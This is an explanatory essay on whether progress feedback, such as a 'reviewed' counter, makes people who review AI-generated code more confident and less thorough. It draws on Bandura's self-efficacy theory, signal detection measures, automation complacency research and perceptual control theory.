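# Does Progress Feedback Make People Who Review AI Output More Confident, and Do They Then Check Less?

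## The question and the terms it needs

AI coding agents use large language models to write software and take actions, such as running commands, on a developer's behalf. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% of a smaller sample did in April 2026. Someone still has to decide whether to keep what the agent wrote. That person is a reviewer, meaning someone who checks an AI system's output and can accept, correct or reject it. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report is also a reviewer.

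A developer is reviewing 200 code changes written by an AI agent, and a counter on her screen reads "140 of 200 reviewed". The counter is a simple form of progress feedback, which is information that a person is advancing towards a goal or improving at a task. It doesn't show whether her 140 decisions were right. That would be outcome feedback, and she may not get any until something breaks.

The question is whether the counter makes her more confident and whether she then checks less. It assumes that feedback raises her confidence, that confidence changes how closely she examines the remaining 60 changes, and that how closely she looks affects how many of their errors she catches. The counter is an easy way to improve her reviews if confidence makes her look harder, but she will miss more errors if confidence makes her ease off.

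Any link may also fail. The reviewer may ignore the counter. She may feel more confident but read exactly as before, or she may read more closely but catch no more errors because reading can't reveal the ones that remain.

(There is a way round the chain, too. A counter close to its end might make her hurry just because she wants to go home, with no change in what she believes about her own ability. So if reviewers who see a counter catch fewer errors, that alone does not show that confidence had anything to do with it. Someone has to measure the confidence as well.)

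### Four things that people call confidence

The word "confidence" covers at least four different beliefs that the developer might hold, and the counter could push them in different directions.

One is her belief that she can find the errors in this agent's code. Psychologists call this self-efficacy, following Albert Bandura, whose *Self-efficacy* (1977) described it as "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior" that a result requires. As Maddux and Kleiman explain in *Self-Efficacy*, a person's belief about her ability can be wrong. The belief is also specific to a task, so the developer can be confident with database queries and unsure with encryption code.

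Bandura added that such beliefs differ in magnitude, generality and strength, and all three matter for a reviewer. Magnitude is the difficulty of the tasks she believes she can do. She may think she can spot a missing semicolon but doubt that she can spot a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes run in an unlucky order. Generality is how far the belief extends beyond the work that produced it, such as from this agent's Python to another agent's Java. Strength is how well the belief holds up against contrary evidence, such as a colleague finding a bug in something she approved.

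Bandura distinguished self-efficacy from outcome expectancy, a person's estimate that a given action will lead to a given result. The developer's outcome expectancy is her belief that careful review will keep faults out of the released product. Suppose her manager routinely overrules her objections to meet a deadline. Her self-efficacy can keep rising as she gets better at finding faults, while her outcome expectancy falls because the product is often released with the faults she found. Or suppose she learns that one flaw in the login code would expose every customer's data. She now thinks careful review of that code would do a great deal of good, but doubts that she can do it.

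Trust in the system is the belief that the agent will perform correctly. It is easy to confuse with self-efficacy because the same evidence affects both. Suppose the developer has found three faults in 140 changes. She might conclude that the agent is very good, which raises her trust in the system but need not change her self-efficacy. She might instead conclude that she is bad at finding its faults, which lowers her self-efficacy. Or she might conclude that she is good at finding them and has found all there were, in which case both can rise. The counter doesn't show which conclusion is correct, and a questionnaire item such as "I feel confident about this review" would not distinguish these cases.

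Finally, she can be certain of one finished judgement. She ran change 87, it crashed, and she is sure that she was right to reject it, though she may still seriously doubt her judgement on the next 60 changes. The reverse also happens: a developer who thinks she is an excellent reviewer may be unsure about approving one particular change because she could not work out what it was for. Cramer, Neal and Brodsky (2009), in *Self-efficacy and Confidence*, made this distinction for witnesses in court. On their account, self-efficacy concerns whether a person can carry out a behaviour, whereas confidence in the narrower sense is a degree of certainty about a perception, event or outcome, typically judged after the attempt. They also report Bandura's 1997 complaint that "confidence" describes how strongly someone believes something without specifying what the belief is about. Researchers also use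 the terms inconsistently. Cramer and colleagues discuss one well-known theory of confidence whose definition seems to them very similar to that of self-efficacy.

Bandura's theory is about self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do a task, and it holds that her own successes influence that belief more than any other source. If this theory is why we expect the counter to work, "confidence" in the three-link chain has to mean the developer's belief that she can find errors. Evidence that people came to trust a machine more, or felt surer of an answer, is only indirect evidence about the chain.

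### Scrutiny and what it catches

Scrutiny is the checking a reviewer does, not how careful the reviewer feels. Because it is behaviour, an observer can measure it in minutes spent, tests run, source files opened, and requirements compared with the code.

People who check one thing carefully may not check another as carefully. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they respond when it asks for permission to act. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. An approved command can delete data, and an approved file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. The developer's counter covers only code changes, so she could read every line, reach 200 of 200, and still have approved a harmful request without a close look.

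Scrutiny is meant to catch flaws, and the terms for describing this come from signal detection theory, the standard account of how observers pick out a signal from background noise. Each change is either flawed or sound, and the reviewer either objects to it or accepts it. Objecting to a flawed change is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. Objecting to a sound change is a false alarm, and accepting one is a correct rejection, where "rejection" means rejecting the idea that something is wrong, not rejecting the change. The hit rate is the share of flawed changes that the reviewer catches.

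A high hit rate is not enough to show that someone is good at this. She could object to all 200 changes and score 100%. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, set out, the theory separates two quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound cases lie in the evidence available to the observer. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the observer demands before calling out a flaw. With H for the hit rate, F for the share of sound changes that draw a false alarm, and z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, the usual formulas are

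d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose 20 of the 200 changes are flawed, and compare two ways the developer might review them.

| | Slow to object | Quick to object |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 20 flawed) | 12 | 16 |
| Misses | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms (of 180 sound) | 13 | 35 |
| Correct rejections | 167 | 145 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Criterion, c | 0.6 | about 0 |

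The hit rate goes up by a third, but she has become no better at telling bad code from good. She now objects on weaker evidence, which produces four extra hits and 22 extra false alarms. That may well be worthwhile if a miss does serious harm. Reading more closely would be a different change, and ought to raise d′. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed making the same distinction for people who oversee AI. They call the tendency to report an error, given the evidence for one, "response bias". Progress feedback could plausibly affect either d′ or response bias. A developer who badly wants the counter to reach 200 might read as closely as ever and still object less often, because every objection means a discussion and a delay.

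Calibration can also mislead when flaws are rare. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right, so someone who is 90% sure of each of many judgements should be right about 90% of the time. Suppose the developer approves all 200 changes unread and puts her certainty at 90% each time. Twenty are flawed, so she is right 180 times in 200. Her calibration over the whole batch is perfect even though her hit rate is zero. A manager would want to know whether her beliefs match her performance on the flawed changes. If she thinks she catches nine flaws in ten but actually catches six, she is overconfident in the sense that matters for review, even if her overall calibration is good.

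Time and activity are weak evidence of how well someone checked. They are convenient because review software can log them automatically and nobody has to know where the flaws are. But twenty minutes on a change may reflect careful reasoning, confusion, or a break, and a reviewer who knows the code may find the fault in one minute with one well-chosen test.

Counts of activity have the same weakness. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. That figure measures the amount of back-and-forth, not how many flaws the reviewers missed. They may have been more careful, or the code may have been worse or taken more explaining. Reviewers also often raise documentation and style when reviewing AI-generated code, and discussing variable names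 for several rounds will not help them find a security hole.

More checking can also fail because the reviewer has no visible sign of the error or cannot interpret the signs that are there. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection task that requires the overseer to have access to the relevant cues, notice them, and interpret them correctly. Effort helps mostly with noticing. A diligent reviewer can miss a silent error, one that produces no visible warning and passes the checks supplied, if she has only those checks to go on. A developer reviewing code in a language she barely knows has access to all the cues but cannot interpret them, even after an hour of study.

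Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the EU's own data protection authority, likewise warns that adding a human to a decision process does not in itself ensure better outcomes. By that standard, even the hit rate is an intermediate measure, because catching a flaw prevents harm only if the reviewer can stop the change. It is still much closer to the goal than a count of changes reviewed.

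### Complacency and automation bias

In research on people who monitor machines, automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants, and missing failures as a result. Suppose two developers skim their agents' work in the same way, and the stakes are equally modest for both. If one agent breaks something in every tenth change and the other in every ten-thousandth, the first developer is complacent and the second is probably using her time sensibly. A low amount of checking or a single missed bug therefore isn't enough to establish complacency without knowing how often the system fails and roughly how much harm a failure does.

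Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Researchers call the first an error of commission. For example, an agent recommends deleting a function as unused, and the developer agrees even though a call to that function is on her screen. The second is an error of omission. For example, an automated scanner raises no alert about a change, and the developer takes that as proof that the change is safe.

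Complacency means checking too little. In automation bias, the machine's recommendation, or its lack of an alert, replaces the reviewer's own judgement, which can happen even when she has checked. The two often occur together, as when she accepts the bad deletion because she never opened the file that would have shown the mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

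Neither definition includes what reviewers believe about themselves. A developer could become complacent because she trusts the agent, because she is overloaded, or because she thinks she is skilled enough to review the output at a glance. Only the last reason involves self-efficacy.

### Why the answer is not obvious

Bandura's 1977 paper predicts that "the stronger the perceived self-efficacy, the more active the efforts." Another tradition in psychology treats effort as a response to the gap between where people are and where they want to be, so a developer who believes the gap has nearly closed has reason to ease off. Bandura himself acknowledged in *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (1982) that people who feel supremely capable see little need to prepare for a learning task. Both predictions apply to a developer who sees "140 of 200 reviewed".

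## How success and news of progress build confidence

The two predictions about effort matter only if the counter changes what the developer believes about herself. In Bandura's theory, it can do so only as evidence of her ability, because people judge how capable they are from what they have done, seen, heard and felt. Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same event, so the effect of "140 of 200 reviewed" depends on what she thinks it shows. She might take it as a sign that she is good at finding errors, or only that she is good at getting through a queue.

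### The four sources

In 1977 Bandura traced self-efficacy to four sources. One is a person's own record of successes (called mastery experiences) and failures. The others are vicarious experience (watching other people do the task), verbal persuasion (being told that they can do it) and emotional arousal (how they interpret signs such as a racing heart or steady hands).

Bandura described in 1982 how doctors use all four sources of confidence with patients recovering from a heart attack. The heart heals quickly, but patients who think they are too weak may keep avoiding exertion. So a patient exercises strenuously on a treadmill and finds that he can do it. Former patients show him that an active life is possible. His doctor tells him what he can do, and explains that a faster heartbeat does not mean another attack is coming.

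Finding a real fault in the agent's code would be a mastery experience for the developer. She would get vicarious experience from watching a colleague find one, and persuasion from a manager who praises her reviews. Arousal would be how much dread she feels when she opens a very long change.

Her own success ranks first because it requires the least inference. Watching her colleague find a security hole tells her something about herself only if she assumes that she resembles the colleague. Bandura reported that people with phobias benefit more from watching someone struggle and succeed than from watching an expert succeed easily, and that they also benefit more when the result is clear. She should therefore gain more confidence from watching a colleague find the hole after two failed attempts than from watching one spot it at once.

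Persuasion has no experience behind it. If her manager calls her an excellent reviewer and a customer finds a bug in her work the next day, the bug will probably count for more. Praise can even backfire. On Bandura's account, raising people's expectations without helping them to succeed is likely to produce failures, which discredit whoever did the persuading and leave the person less sure than before. (It works better alongside practical help. People who hear that they are capable and also get some assistance are likely to try harder than people who get only the assistance.)

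Bodily signs are ambiguous. Good actors feel nervous before a play and go on stage anyway, because they treat nerves as normal and know from experience that they can act.

### The snake experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from people with a severe fear of snakes. Treating this fear is very different from reviewing code, but it is well suited to testing the theory. These people almost never encounter a snake outside the treatment, so little else can change their beliefs between sessions.

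In the experiment Bandura reported in 1977, some participants handled a boa constrictor with a therapist's help. They worked up to holding it in front of their faces and letting it crawl in their laps, then spent a short time alone with it. Others only watched the therapist do the same things for the same length of time, and a control group had no treatment. Participants privately marked which of 18 increasingly frightening tasks they thought they could do, and rated how certain they were of each. The researchers then tested them with a different boa and with a corn snake, which looks very different from a boa.

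The people who had handled the snake ended with higher and stronger self-efficacy than those who had watched, and it carried over more widely. The watchers did better than the untreated group. In both treated groups, people who thought they could do more tended to do more, with a correlation of 0.83 for the handlers and 0.84 for the watchers, where 1 would be a perfect match. On individual tasks, what people said they could do matched what they did 89% of the time among the handlers and 86% among the watchers.

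A further comparison matters more for reviewers because it involves people with the same record of success. Everyone who went through the handling treatment had already done everything the later test would require, but not all of them were fully confident afterwards. Predicting that each person would repeat that full performance was wrong 28% of the time for the new boa and 52% of the time for the corn snake. Predicting from whether they were fully confident was wrong 21% and 24% of the time. So people's confidence did not simply reflect what they had done, and once the task changed, it predicted their performance slightly better for the boa and much better for the corn snake.

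But these are correlations, and the confident people may have differed from the others in some other way. Bandura's 1982 article described a more direct test, which he ran with two colleagues. They assigned each phobic person a target level of self-efficacy (low, medium or high). The person mastered one task at a time, and the researchers measured self-efficacy after each task until it reached the target. They then tested what the person would do. Groups with higher targets did more. When the researchers raised self-efficacy further in the same people and tested them again, performance rose.

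People in the high group had also had more practice, which could also explain why they did more. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which participants only watched. A demonstrator showed how the feared animal behaves in many situations and how to control it, until the watchers' self-efficacy reached a low or a medium target. There was no high target because some people would have needed to handle the animal themselves to reach it. The medium group again did more than the low group.

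That accounts for practice, but people who reached the medium level may also have learned more about handling the animal. Experiments of this kind probably can't fully avoid the problem, since whatever gives people good reason to feel capable tends to make them more capable.

Bandura himself also stated a limit. Everyone in the 1977 study was physically able to pick up a snake and had some reason to want to, so doubt about whether they could do it was the main thing holding them back. Where people differ a lot in skill, skill will affect the results too. A developer who has never understood race conditions will miss them however confident she becomes.

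### When a success counts

The 1982 article also describes individual patients during treatment, whose confidence did not rise in step with their achievements. One woman's self-efficacy jumped after her first successes, stayed flat while she mastered one task after another, and reached its maximum after one more. One man's self-efficacy exceeded his performance at every step. A third patient's self-efficacy started above performance, later fell below it, and finally exceeded it again. Bandura attributed this to people responding more to how they interpret a success than to the success itself. He and others have proposed several rules for how people make that interpretation.

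A success raises self-efficacy more when people credit their own skill than when they credit luck or outside help, and the more help they get, the more likely they are to credit it. If a scanner highlights line 212 of a change and a developer finds the bug there, she may reasonably credit the scanner rather than her own skill. The snake treatment dealt with this by giving people a lot of help at first, then withdrawing it and leaving them to succeed alone, whereas a reviewer who always has the scanner on never gets to succeed without it.

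Safeguards have a similar effect. Bandura noted that people may act boldly where they feel protected but remain just as doubtful about acting without protection. If a senior colleague checks everything after her, the developer can approve changes quickly for months without becoming more confident that she could review them alone.

Difficulty matters because people learn nothing new about themselves from succeeding at something easy. Finding one race condition could add a lot more to the developer's self-efficacy than finding ten missing semicolons, which should add little.

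A success that took little effort suggests high ability, so it should raise self-efficacy more than the same success after a long struggle. This could do some harm in reviewing, because the developer may skim a change, approve it, hear nothing more and count that as an easy success. The theory then predicts that she gains more confidence than if she had read the change carefully for an hour and heard nothing more.

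(The rule about effort is not the whole story, though. In an experiment with children who lacked subtraction skills, telling them that effort explained what they had already achieved led to faster progress and higher self-efficacy. For someone who has been failing, the news that work pays off may be more encouraging than a verdict on talent.)

Failures lower self-efficacy most when they come early and repeatedly. After many successes, an occasional failure lowers it less, and a failure that someone overcomes through persistence can make them more persistent. So if two reviewers each let five serious bugs through in a year, but one of them let all five through in January, before she had caught any, she should be the less confident of the two at the end of the year.

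Then there is the rate of progress, which is the rule most relevant to progress feedback. Bandura held that people who meet setbacks but can see that they are improving will gain more self-efficacy than people who succeed but whose improvement has levelled off. Imagine that an employer tests two reviewers each month with ten known errors. Over four months one finds 2, 5, 4 and 7, and the other finds 5, 8, 8 and 8. The second reviewer was better every month. But over the last three months the theory expects the first to gain more self-efficacy, despite her setback, because she can see herself getting better. (It does not follow that she ends up the more confident of the two, because the second may have started much higher.)

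This is a claim about how people judge themselves, and Bandura stated it in 1977 without citing an experiment for it. If it is right, a display of progress can raise confidence in a way that a display of current performance cannot. The developer's count of reviewed changes goes up for as long as she keeps clicking, even if her skill has leveled off. Someone who took that count as a measure of how she was doing would see steady improvement and no setbacks.

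A success can even lower self-efficacy. Some of the phobic patients completed a task but became less confident because they noticed something frightening about the animal or a weakness in how they were coping. The same could easily happen to a reviewer. She might open a file by mistake, find a serious security hole in it, and realise that she would never have looked there on purpose. She has caught one more error, but she now has good reason to trust herself less.

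Bandura expected people's beliefs about their ability to differ most from their performance when it is unclear what a task requires. He also expected people who underestimate a task's demands to overestimate how well they can do it. The requirements of reviewing are often unclear. If the developer thinks her job is to check that the code runs and looks tidy, she may be right that she does it well. She would be much less sure if she knew that the job included working out what happens when two users submit the same form at once.

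Bandura wrote that in habitual routines, people act on what they already know they can do and give it little further thought until something significant changes. By change 140, the developer may not be weighing any evidence about her ability. If the agent switches to a new model that behaves differently and makes different mistakes, she should reassess her ability, but she will do so only if she notices the difference.

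### Letting someone else take control

People do not always want mastery experiences. Learning a skill takes long work, keeping it up takes more, and whoever is in control is also responsible when things go wrong. People may instead give up control and seek security through some influence over those who have it, which Bandura called "proxy control". One example would be a patient who picks a good surgeon and follows instructions.

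Relying on someone else makes a person's security depend on the other's competence and goodwill, and she loses chances to build the skill herself. People who doubt their ability can come to depend on others, get less practice, and then have even more reason to doubt it. Bandura cited experiments by Miller and her associates in which people faced something unpleasant that either they or someone else could handle. Those who believed they were better at coping dealt with it themselves. Those who believed they were less skilled readily let the other person do it, which protected them but left the other person with the work and the worry.

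For a reviewer, proxy control would mean letting an AI system find the errors while she chooses only which system to use and what to ask of it. She might ask the agent to check its own code, or ask a second agent to check the first. If the software turns out well, she has succeeded at managing agents and may become more confident at that, but she hasn't succeeded at finding errors. Miller's results suggest that reviewers who doubt themselves would hand over the checking most readily, and they are also the people who most need the practice.

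That is an extrapolation, because the participants in those experiments handed control to people, not software. The same caution applies to some experiments by the psychologist Ellen Langer that Bandura discussed alongside proxy control. The mere presence of a very confident person made people worse at routine skills, and people did familiar tasks less well after someone gave them a subordinate role or an inferior label. An agent that explains its code with complete assurance might undermine a reviewer in a similar way, and so might a job description that calls the agent the "engineer" and the reviewer the "approver". But Langer's experiments didn't involve machines, and Bandura wrote that the mechanism was still unclear.

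### What happens when people see their progress

The evidence on progress itself comes mainly from education. Bandura and Schunk (1981) argued that people need a standard to judge how they are doing, and that a distant goal is a poor standard because it gives too few clear signs of progress. Nearby subgoals give people regular signs that they are mastering the task.

Researchers tested how goals affected children who were far behind in mathematics and had no interest in it. The children worked through a course of self-directed learning with either nearby subgoals, only a distant goal, or no goals. Those with nearby subgoals progressed rapidly, learned a good deal of arithmetic and became much more confident that they could solve problems. Their estimates of what they could solve also closely matched what they then solved. When later allowed to choose what to do, they showed notable interest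 in doing more arithmetic. The distant goal had no demonstrable effect.

The children with nearby subgoals learned more arithmetic than the others, so their confidence had a basis in skill. The experiment shows that dividing up a task can help people learn and that their confidence grows as they do, but not that the visible steps would have raised confidence if the children had learned nothing. The result therefore can't be applied directly to the counter, even though "140 of 200" also breaks a long job into visible steps.

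Schunk writes in *Goal Setting and Self-Efficacy During Self-Regulated Learning* that students who see satisfactory progress towards a goal feel capable of improving their skills. The developer needs a slightly different belief, that she can already do the work. A novice who has gone from catching one error in ten to catching three has excellent reason to think she can improve, but not yet to think she can review code for a bank. Progress feedback may strengthen both beliefs, and a manager who asks only whether she feels confident will not find out which one has changed.

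Duijnhouwer, Prins and Stokking (2010), in a study cited by *The Effects of Progress Feedback and Writing Self-Efficacy*, tested the effect of news of progress more directly by varying the feedback given to students who were learning to write. Progress feedback here meant information that a student's performance had improved since the previous assignment. The researchers expected it to raise self-efficacy, but it did so only when it conveyed substantial progress. They suggested that the effect depended on the balance between the aspects of writing that had improved and those that had not.

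If the study is right about the balance, mentioning some improvement is not enough to build confidence. The developer might learn that she has become better at spotting unsafe database queries but no better at spotting race conditions, memory leaks or missing permission checks. This progress feedback is true, but she could reasonably take it as bad news. The study also weakens the idea that any display of progress will build confidence. A counter that moves from 140 to 141 shows very little progress, even if she accepts it as a measure of how well she is doing.

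Helpful feedback can also lower confidence. In related work on student writing, feedback that supplied strategies for improvement lowered self-efficacy, especially among students who already had little. Students took the advice partly as a sign that the teacher underestimated them, but they still planned and revised more. So a review tool that responds to each missed bug with a lesson on how to find such bugs might improve a reviewer's work while lowering her confidence.

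The students in these studies were learning a skill that someone could assess. The arithmetic problems had answers, and telling a student that their writing had improved since the last assignment presupposes that someone had judged both pieces. "Progress" therefore meant progress at the skill the students were trying to learn. The developer's counter involves no such assessment.

### What each kind of feedback should do to a reviewer

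The table lists predictions from Bandura's theory for the counter and four other things a review tool might display. They concern only the developer's self-efficacy for finding errors, and they are derived from the theory, not from experiments.

| What the screen shows | What it is evidence of | Predicted effect on self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Items completed: "140 of 200 reviewed" | Getting through the work | Little or none, unless she mistakes finishing for reviewing well |
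| Approvals without complaint: "no problems reported in 197 of 200" | Sound code, good reviewing, or faults that nobody has noticed yet | A rise, often without good reason |
| Errors caught: "12 faults found this month" | Real successes, but with no sign of how many she missed | A rise, larger for hard errors that she found unaided |
| Hit rate on known errors: "found 7 of 10 test errors" | Her ability to find errors of that kind | A rise or a fall, depending on the result and its trend |
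| The AI's success: "the agent's code passed 98% of tests" | The agent's ability | No direct effect, though it may raise her trust in the agent |

A count of completed items should raise confidence the least, provided the reviewer thinks about what it means. But Bandura observed that when people cannot easily judge competence from performance, they treat the size of a reward as information about how well they did. A badge for reviewing 1,000 changes rewards volume, but a developer who gets no other response to her reviews may well take it as a sign of her skill.

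(A reward for volume might not please her for long, either. Both children and adults tend to lose interest in an activity when someone rewards them simply for doing it, and to keep or gain interest when the reward depends on how well they do it. Bandura gave the example of a garment worker paid by the shirt, who is unlikely to grow fond of sewing.)

Approval without complaint looks much more like a success, because she made a judgement and nothing seems to have gone wrong. But it can mean little. In the earlier batch, 20 of the 200 changes are flawed. Suppose that, in the first month, users report 15% of the flaws that get through. If she approves everything unread, all 20 flaws get through and users report three of them. Her screen shows no problems with 197 of her 200 approvals, or 98.5%. If she reads carefully, catches 12 of the flaws and approves the other 188 changes, eight flaws get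 through and users report about one. Her screen then shows 99.5%, so catching 60% of the flaws raises the figure by only one percentage point.

Her success also meets several of the conditions under which success raises confidence most. She succeeds repeatedly, with few early failures, and without help. If she skimmed, she succeeded with hardly any effort, so she can attribute the success to talent.

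A misleading run of quiet approvals may affect the developer's self-efficacy, although Bandura expected in 1977 that reassurance based on deception would be short-lived. Researchers had given people with phobias false readings of their bodily reactions, which suggested that a feared object no longer upset them. In the better studies, this changed their behavior little or not at all. But people with a fear of heights find out that the reassurance was false as soon as they stand on a high balcony, while the developer may find out months later or never. And by 1982 Bandura was citing experiments in which researchers misled people about their physical abilities, and the false belief changed how long they kept going in a contest.

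Each error the reviewer catches is a mastery experience in the full sense, because she looked for a fault and found it (as long as the scanner did not find it for her). But the total depends on how many errors there were to find, so it can fall while she improves. Suppose the agent makes 20 errors in every 100 changes and she catches 12. The agent's maker then releases a better version that makes only 10 errors in every 100, and she catches seven. Her hit rate has risen from 60% to 70%, but she sees her monthly catch drop by almost half. By the rule about rates of progress, she should lose confidence just as she gets better. If the agent got worse instead, she would catch more errors without having learned anything, and her confidence should rise.

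A hit rate on known errors avoids that problem because someone knows how many errors there were. The employer might slip ten faulty changes into her queue and afterwards show her which ones she found. This feedback measures how well she reviews, so her self-efficacy could end up close to her actual ability. She would also need to see her false alarms, since she could find all ten by objecting to everything. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones, because catching ten easy errors should add little to her confidence if she realises they were easy, and too much if she doesn't.

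Small tests give noisy results, though, and noise can look like progress. Suppose her true hit rate stays at 60%. If she faces ten known errors in each of two months, she has about a one in four chance of finding at least two more in the second month than in the first. She might go from five to seven and feel that she is improving. She is equally likely to find at least two fewer and feel that she is slipping. A drop in her first few weeks could do more harm, since early failures matter most.

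The agent's success is evidence about the agent. It is a poor example of vicarious experience, which works by letting people compare themselves with someone similar who does the same task. The agent is not much like the reviewer, and it was writing code, not reviewing it. A colleague who found subtle bugs while reviewing code would be a better example. When the reviewer and the agent work together for a long time, she may start to take credit for results that are mostly the agent's. If she is honest with herself about who did what, the agent's good results give her more reason to rely on it, but no more reason to think she could catch its mistakes.

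Only two of the five involve mastery experiences of reviewing: catching a real error, and finding one that somebody else already knew was there. Only the known errors also show her what she missed. A long run of approvals without complaint is the easiest to mistake for a mastery experience, because approving a flawed change feels the same to her as approving a sound one until somebody complains. Taken at face value, the counter on her screen measures a different achievement, getting through the changes. She has dealt with 140 and can be fairly confident of dealing with the other 60.

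## Does confidence raise or lower effort?

Suppose something does convince the developer, after 140 changes, that she is good at finding this agent's errors. Bandura's main claim is that she will work harder on change 141 than she would if she doubted herself. He wrote in 1982 that when people run into difficulties, those with serious doubts about their ability slacken or give up, while those with a strong sense of self-efficacy try harder. He argued that this is partly because people who doubt themselves dwell on their shortcomings and imagine problems as worse than they are, which leaves less attention for the work. A doubtful developer who can't follow a function may spend ten minutes worrying that everyone else on the team would have understood it, while a confident one would spend that time studying the function.

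The claim is about people who have met an obstacle. A person with a phobia who doesn't try hard enough can see that he isn't holding the snake, and a pupil who stops early can see that the problem is unsolved. A reviewer who reads too little and notices nothing odd has no obstacle to persist against. She approves the change, just as she would if she had read it carefully and found nothing.

### Performing and preparing

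Bandura's exception for people who feel supremely capable applies while they are still learning. He wrote that "some self-doubt bestirs learning but hinders adept execution of acquired capabilities."

His evidence came from Gavriel Salomon, who studied how hard children work at learning from different media. Salomon's paper *The Differential Investment of Mental Effort in Learning from Different Sources* defines mental effort as the number of "nonautomatic elaborations" a learner applies to a unit of material. For example, following the plot of a film is mostly automatic, but a viewer who stops to ask why a character lied is making an elaboration. Salomon argued that people decide how much effort to make partly based on how demanding they think the source is.

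With media that children considered difficult, Bandura reported, the more confident learners put in a lot of mental effort and learned more. With media that they considered easy, the more confident learners put in less effort and learned poorly. The easy medium was television and the hard one was print, as the title of a review of the following 30 years of research recalls: *Television Is Still “Easy” and Print Is Still “Tough”?* (2018). Children also felt more capable with television than with print, tried less hard at it, and scored lower on a later test. (Salomon measured effort by asking the children, so some of them may have misjudged how hard they had tried.)

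So confidence went with more effort when the material looked hard and less when it looked easy. If that carries over to code, a confident developer would dig into a change that looks hard and skim one that looks simple. An agent's code may be neatly laid out, with sensible names and a fluent explanation at the top. She could easily put little effort into checking it, as children did with television, even though a neat layout is no evidence that the code is right.

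Reviewing involves both performing a known skill and preparing. A reviewer may already know how to read Python and write a test, but before she can judge a change, she has to learn what it is for, which other files depend on it and what the agent assumed about the data. She can skip this preparation and still press "approve". A surgeon studies the scans the day before operating, so a colleague could notice if the surgeon skipped them. A reviewer prepares and judges in one sitting, so nobody can see where the preparation ends and the judging begins.

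On Bandura's account, more confidence should help the developer with the checking she does, but it might also lead her to do less of the learning that tells her what to check. He thought the best state of mind combined strong self-efficacy with some uncertainty about how challenging the task was, rather than fundamental doubts about oneself. For the developer, that would mean thinking "I can find the faults in this sort of code, and this change may well contain one." Each fault she finds strengthens her belief that she can find them, but each clean change probably weakens her belief that the next one may contain a fault.

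### Effort as the closing of a gap

Bandura treated the confident person who prepares too little as an exception, but in perceptual control theory, which William Powers developed in the 1970s, people normally ease off when things seem to be going well. According to the theory, a person works a little like a thermostat, which runs the heating while the temperature it registers is below the one someone has set. People compare what they perceive with what they want, and act to close the gap.

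*Perceptual Control Theory* (2022) puts this into four equations:

p = KᵢQᵢ

e = r − p

Qₒ = Kₒe

Qᵢ = K_f Qₒ + K_d D

Qᵢ is how thoroughly the developer has examined change 141. Her sense of that thoroughness is p, and the thoroughness she wants is r. The gap between them is e, and her effort, Qₒ, is proportional to it. The last equation describes how her effort and any outside disturbance, D, affect the state of the review. A colleague changing the requirements halfway through would be one such disturbance. Each K is a constant that converts input to output at one point in the loop.

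Substituting each equation into the next, and writing G for the product KᵢKₒK_f, gives

p = (G r + KᵢK_d D) / (1 + G).

When G is large, p ends up very close to r, almost regardless of the disturbance. People therefore keep working until what they perceive matches what they want. (The equations fit best where someone has to hold a quantity steady, such as a car's position in its lane. Checking stays done once she has done it, so her effort can stop altogether when the gap seems closed.)

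The loop brings her perception of how much she has checked close to her goal, but that perception may be wrong. Suppose she overestimates how much she has checked by b, so that p = KᵢQᵢ + b. When G is large, p still ends up close to r, so the amount she has actually checked, KᵢQᵢ, ends up close to r − b. If she wants to check ten requirements and overestimates how many she has checked by three, she will stop at seven and feel that she has finished.

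*The moderating role of narcissism* (Beattie, Dempsey and colleagues, 2017) sets out a control-theory argument that people with high self-efficacy, or confidence in their ability to do a task, may overestimate their progress towards a goal and cut their effort too soon.

The two theories also differ on how success affects later performance. According to Cinks and Austers (2021), both success and failure can improve it in Bandura's theory, while in control theory failure improves it and success makes it worse. After the developer catches a difficult bug, Bandura would expect her to put more effort into the next change, and Powers would expect her to relax a little.

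Both sides predict that confident people will take on harder goals and stay committed to them. They disagree about how much effort people spend on a goal once they have accepted it.

The counter on her screen shows only that she has 60 changes left to review. She has to judge for herself how far her examination of change 141 falls short of what she intended, and she could misjudge it because she feels confident.

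### The experiments behind the disagreement

Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, ran the best-known tests of the control-theory prediction. His early tests used Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden colour pattern from the computer's feedback on each guess.

*The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, 2001) reports a study in which 56 undergraduates played a game repeatedly and reported their self-efficacy along the way. Playing well raised a person's self-efficacy, but higher self-efficacy was followed by a worse result in that person's next game.

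This finding is about changes within one person, and differences between people can go the other way. Players with higher average self-efficacy also performed better on average, with a correlation of 0.54. Similarly, the most confident developer on a team may be its best reviewer but still review worst on the days she feels most confident.

(There is an arithmetical trap in within-person results. If researchers compare each game with the player's own average, one very good game raises the average and makes the games after it look a little worse. Since the good game also raises self-efficacy, high self-efficacy could precede "worse" games without causing anything.)

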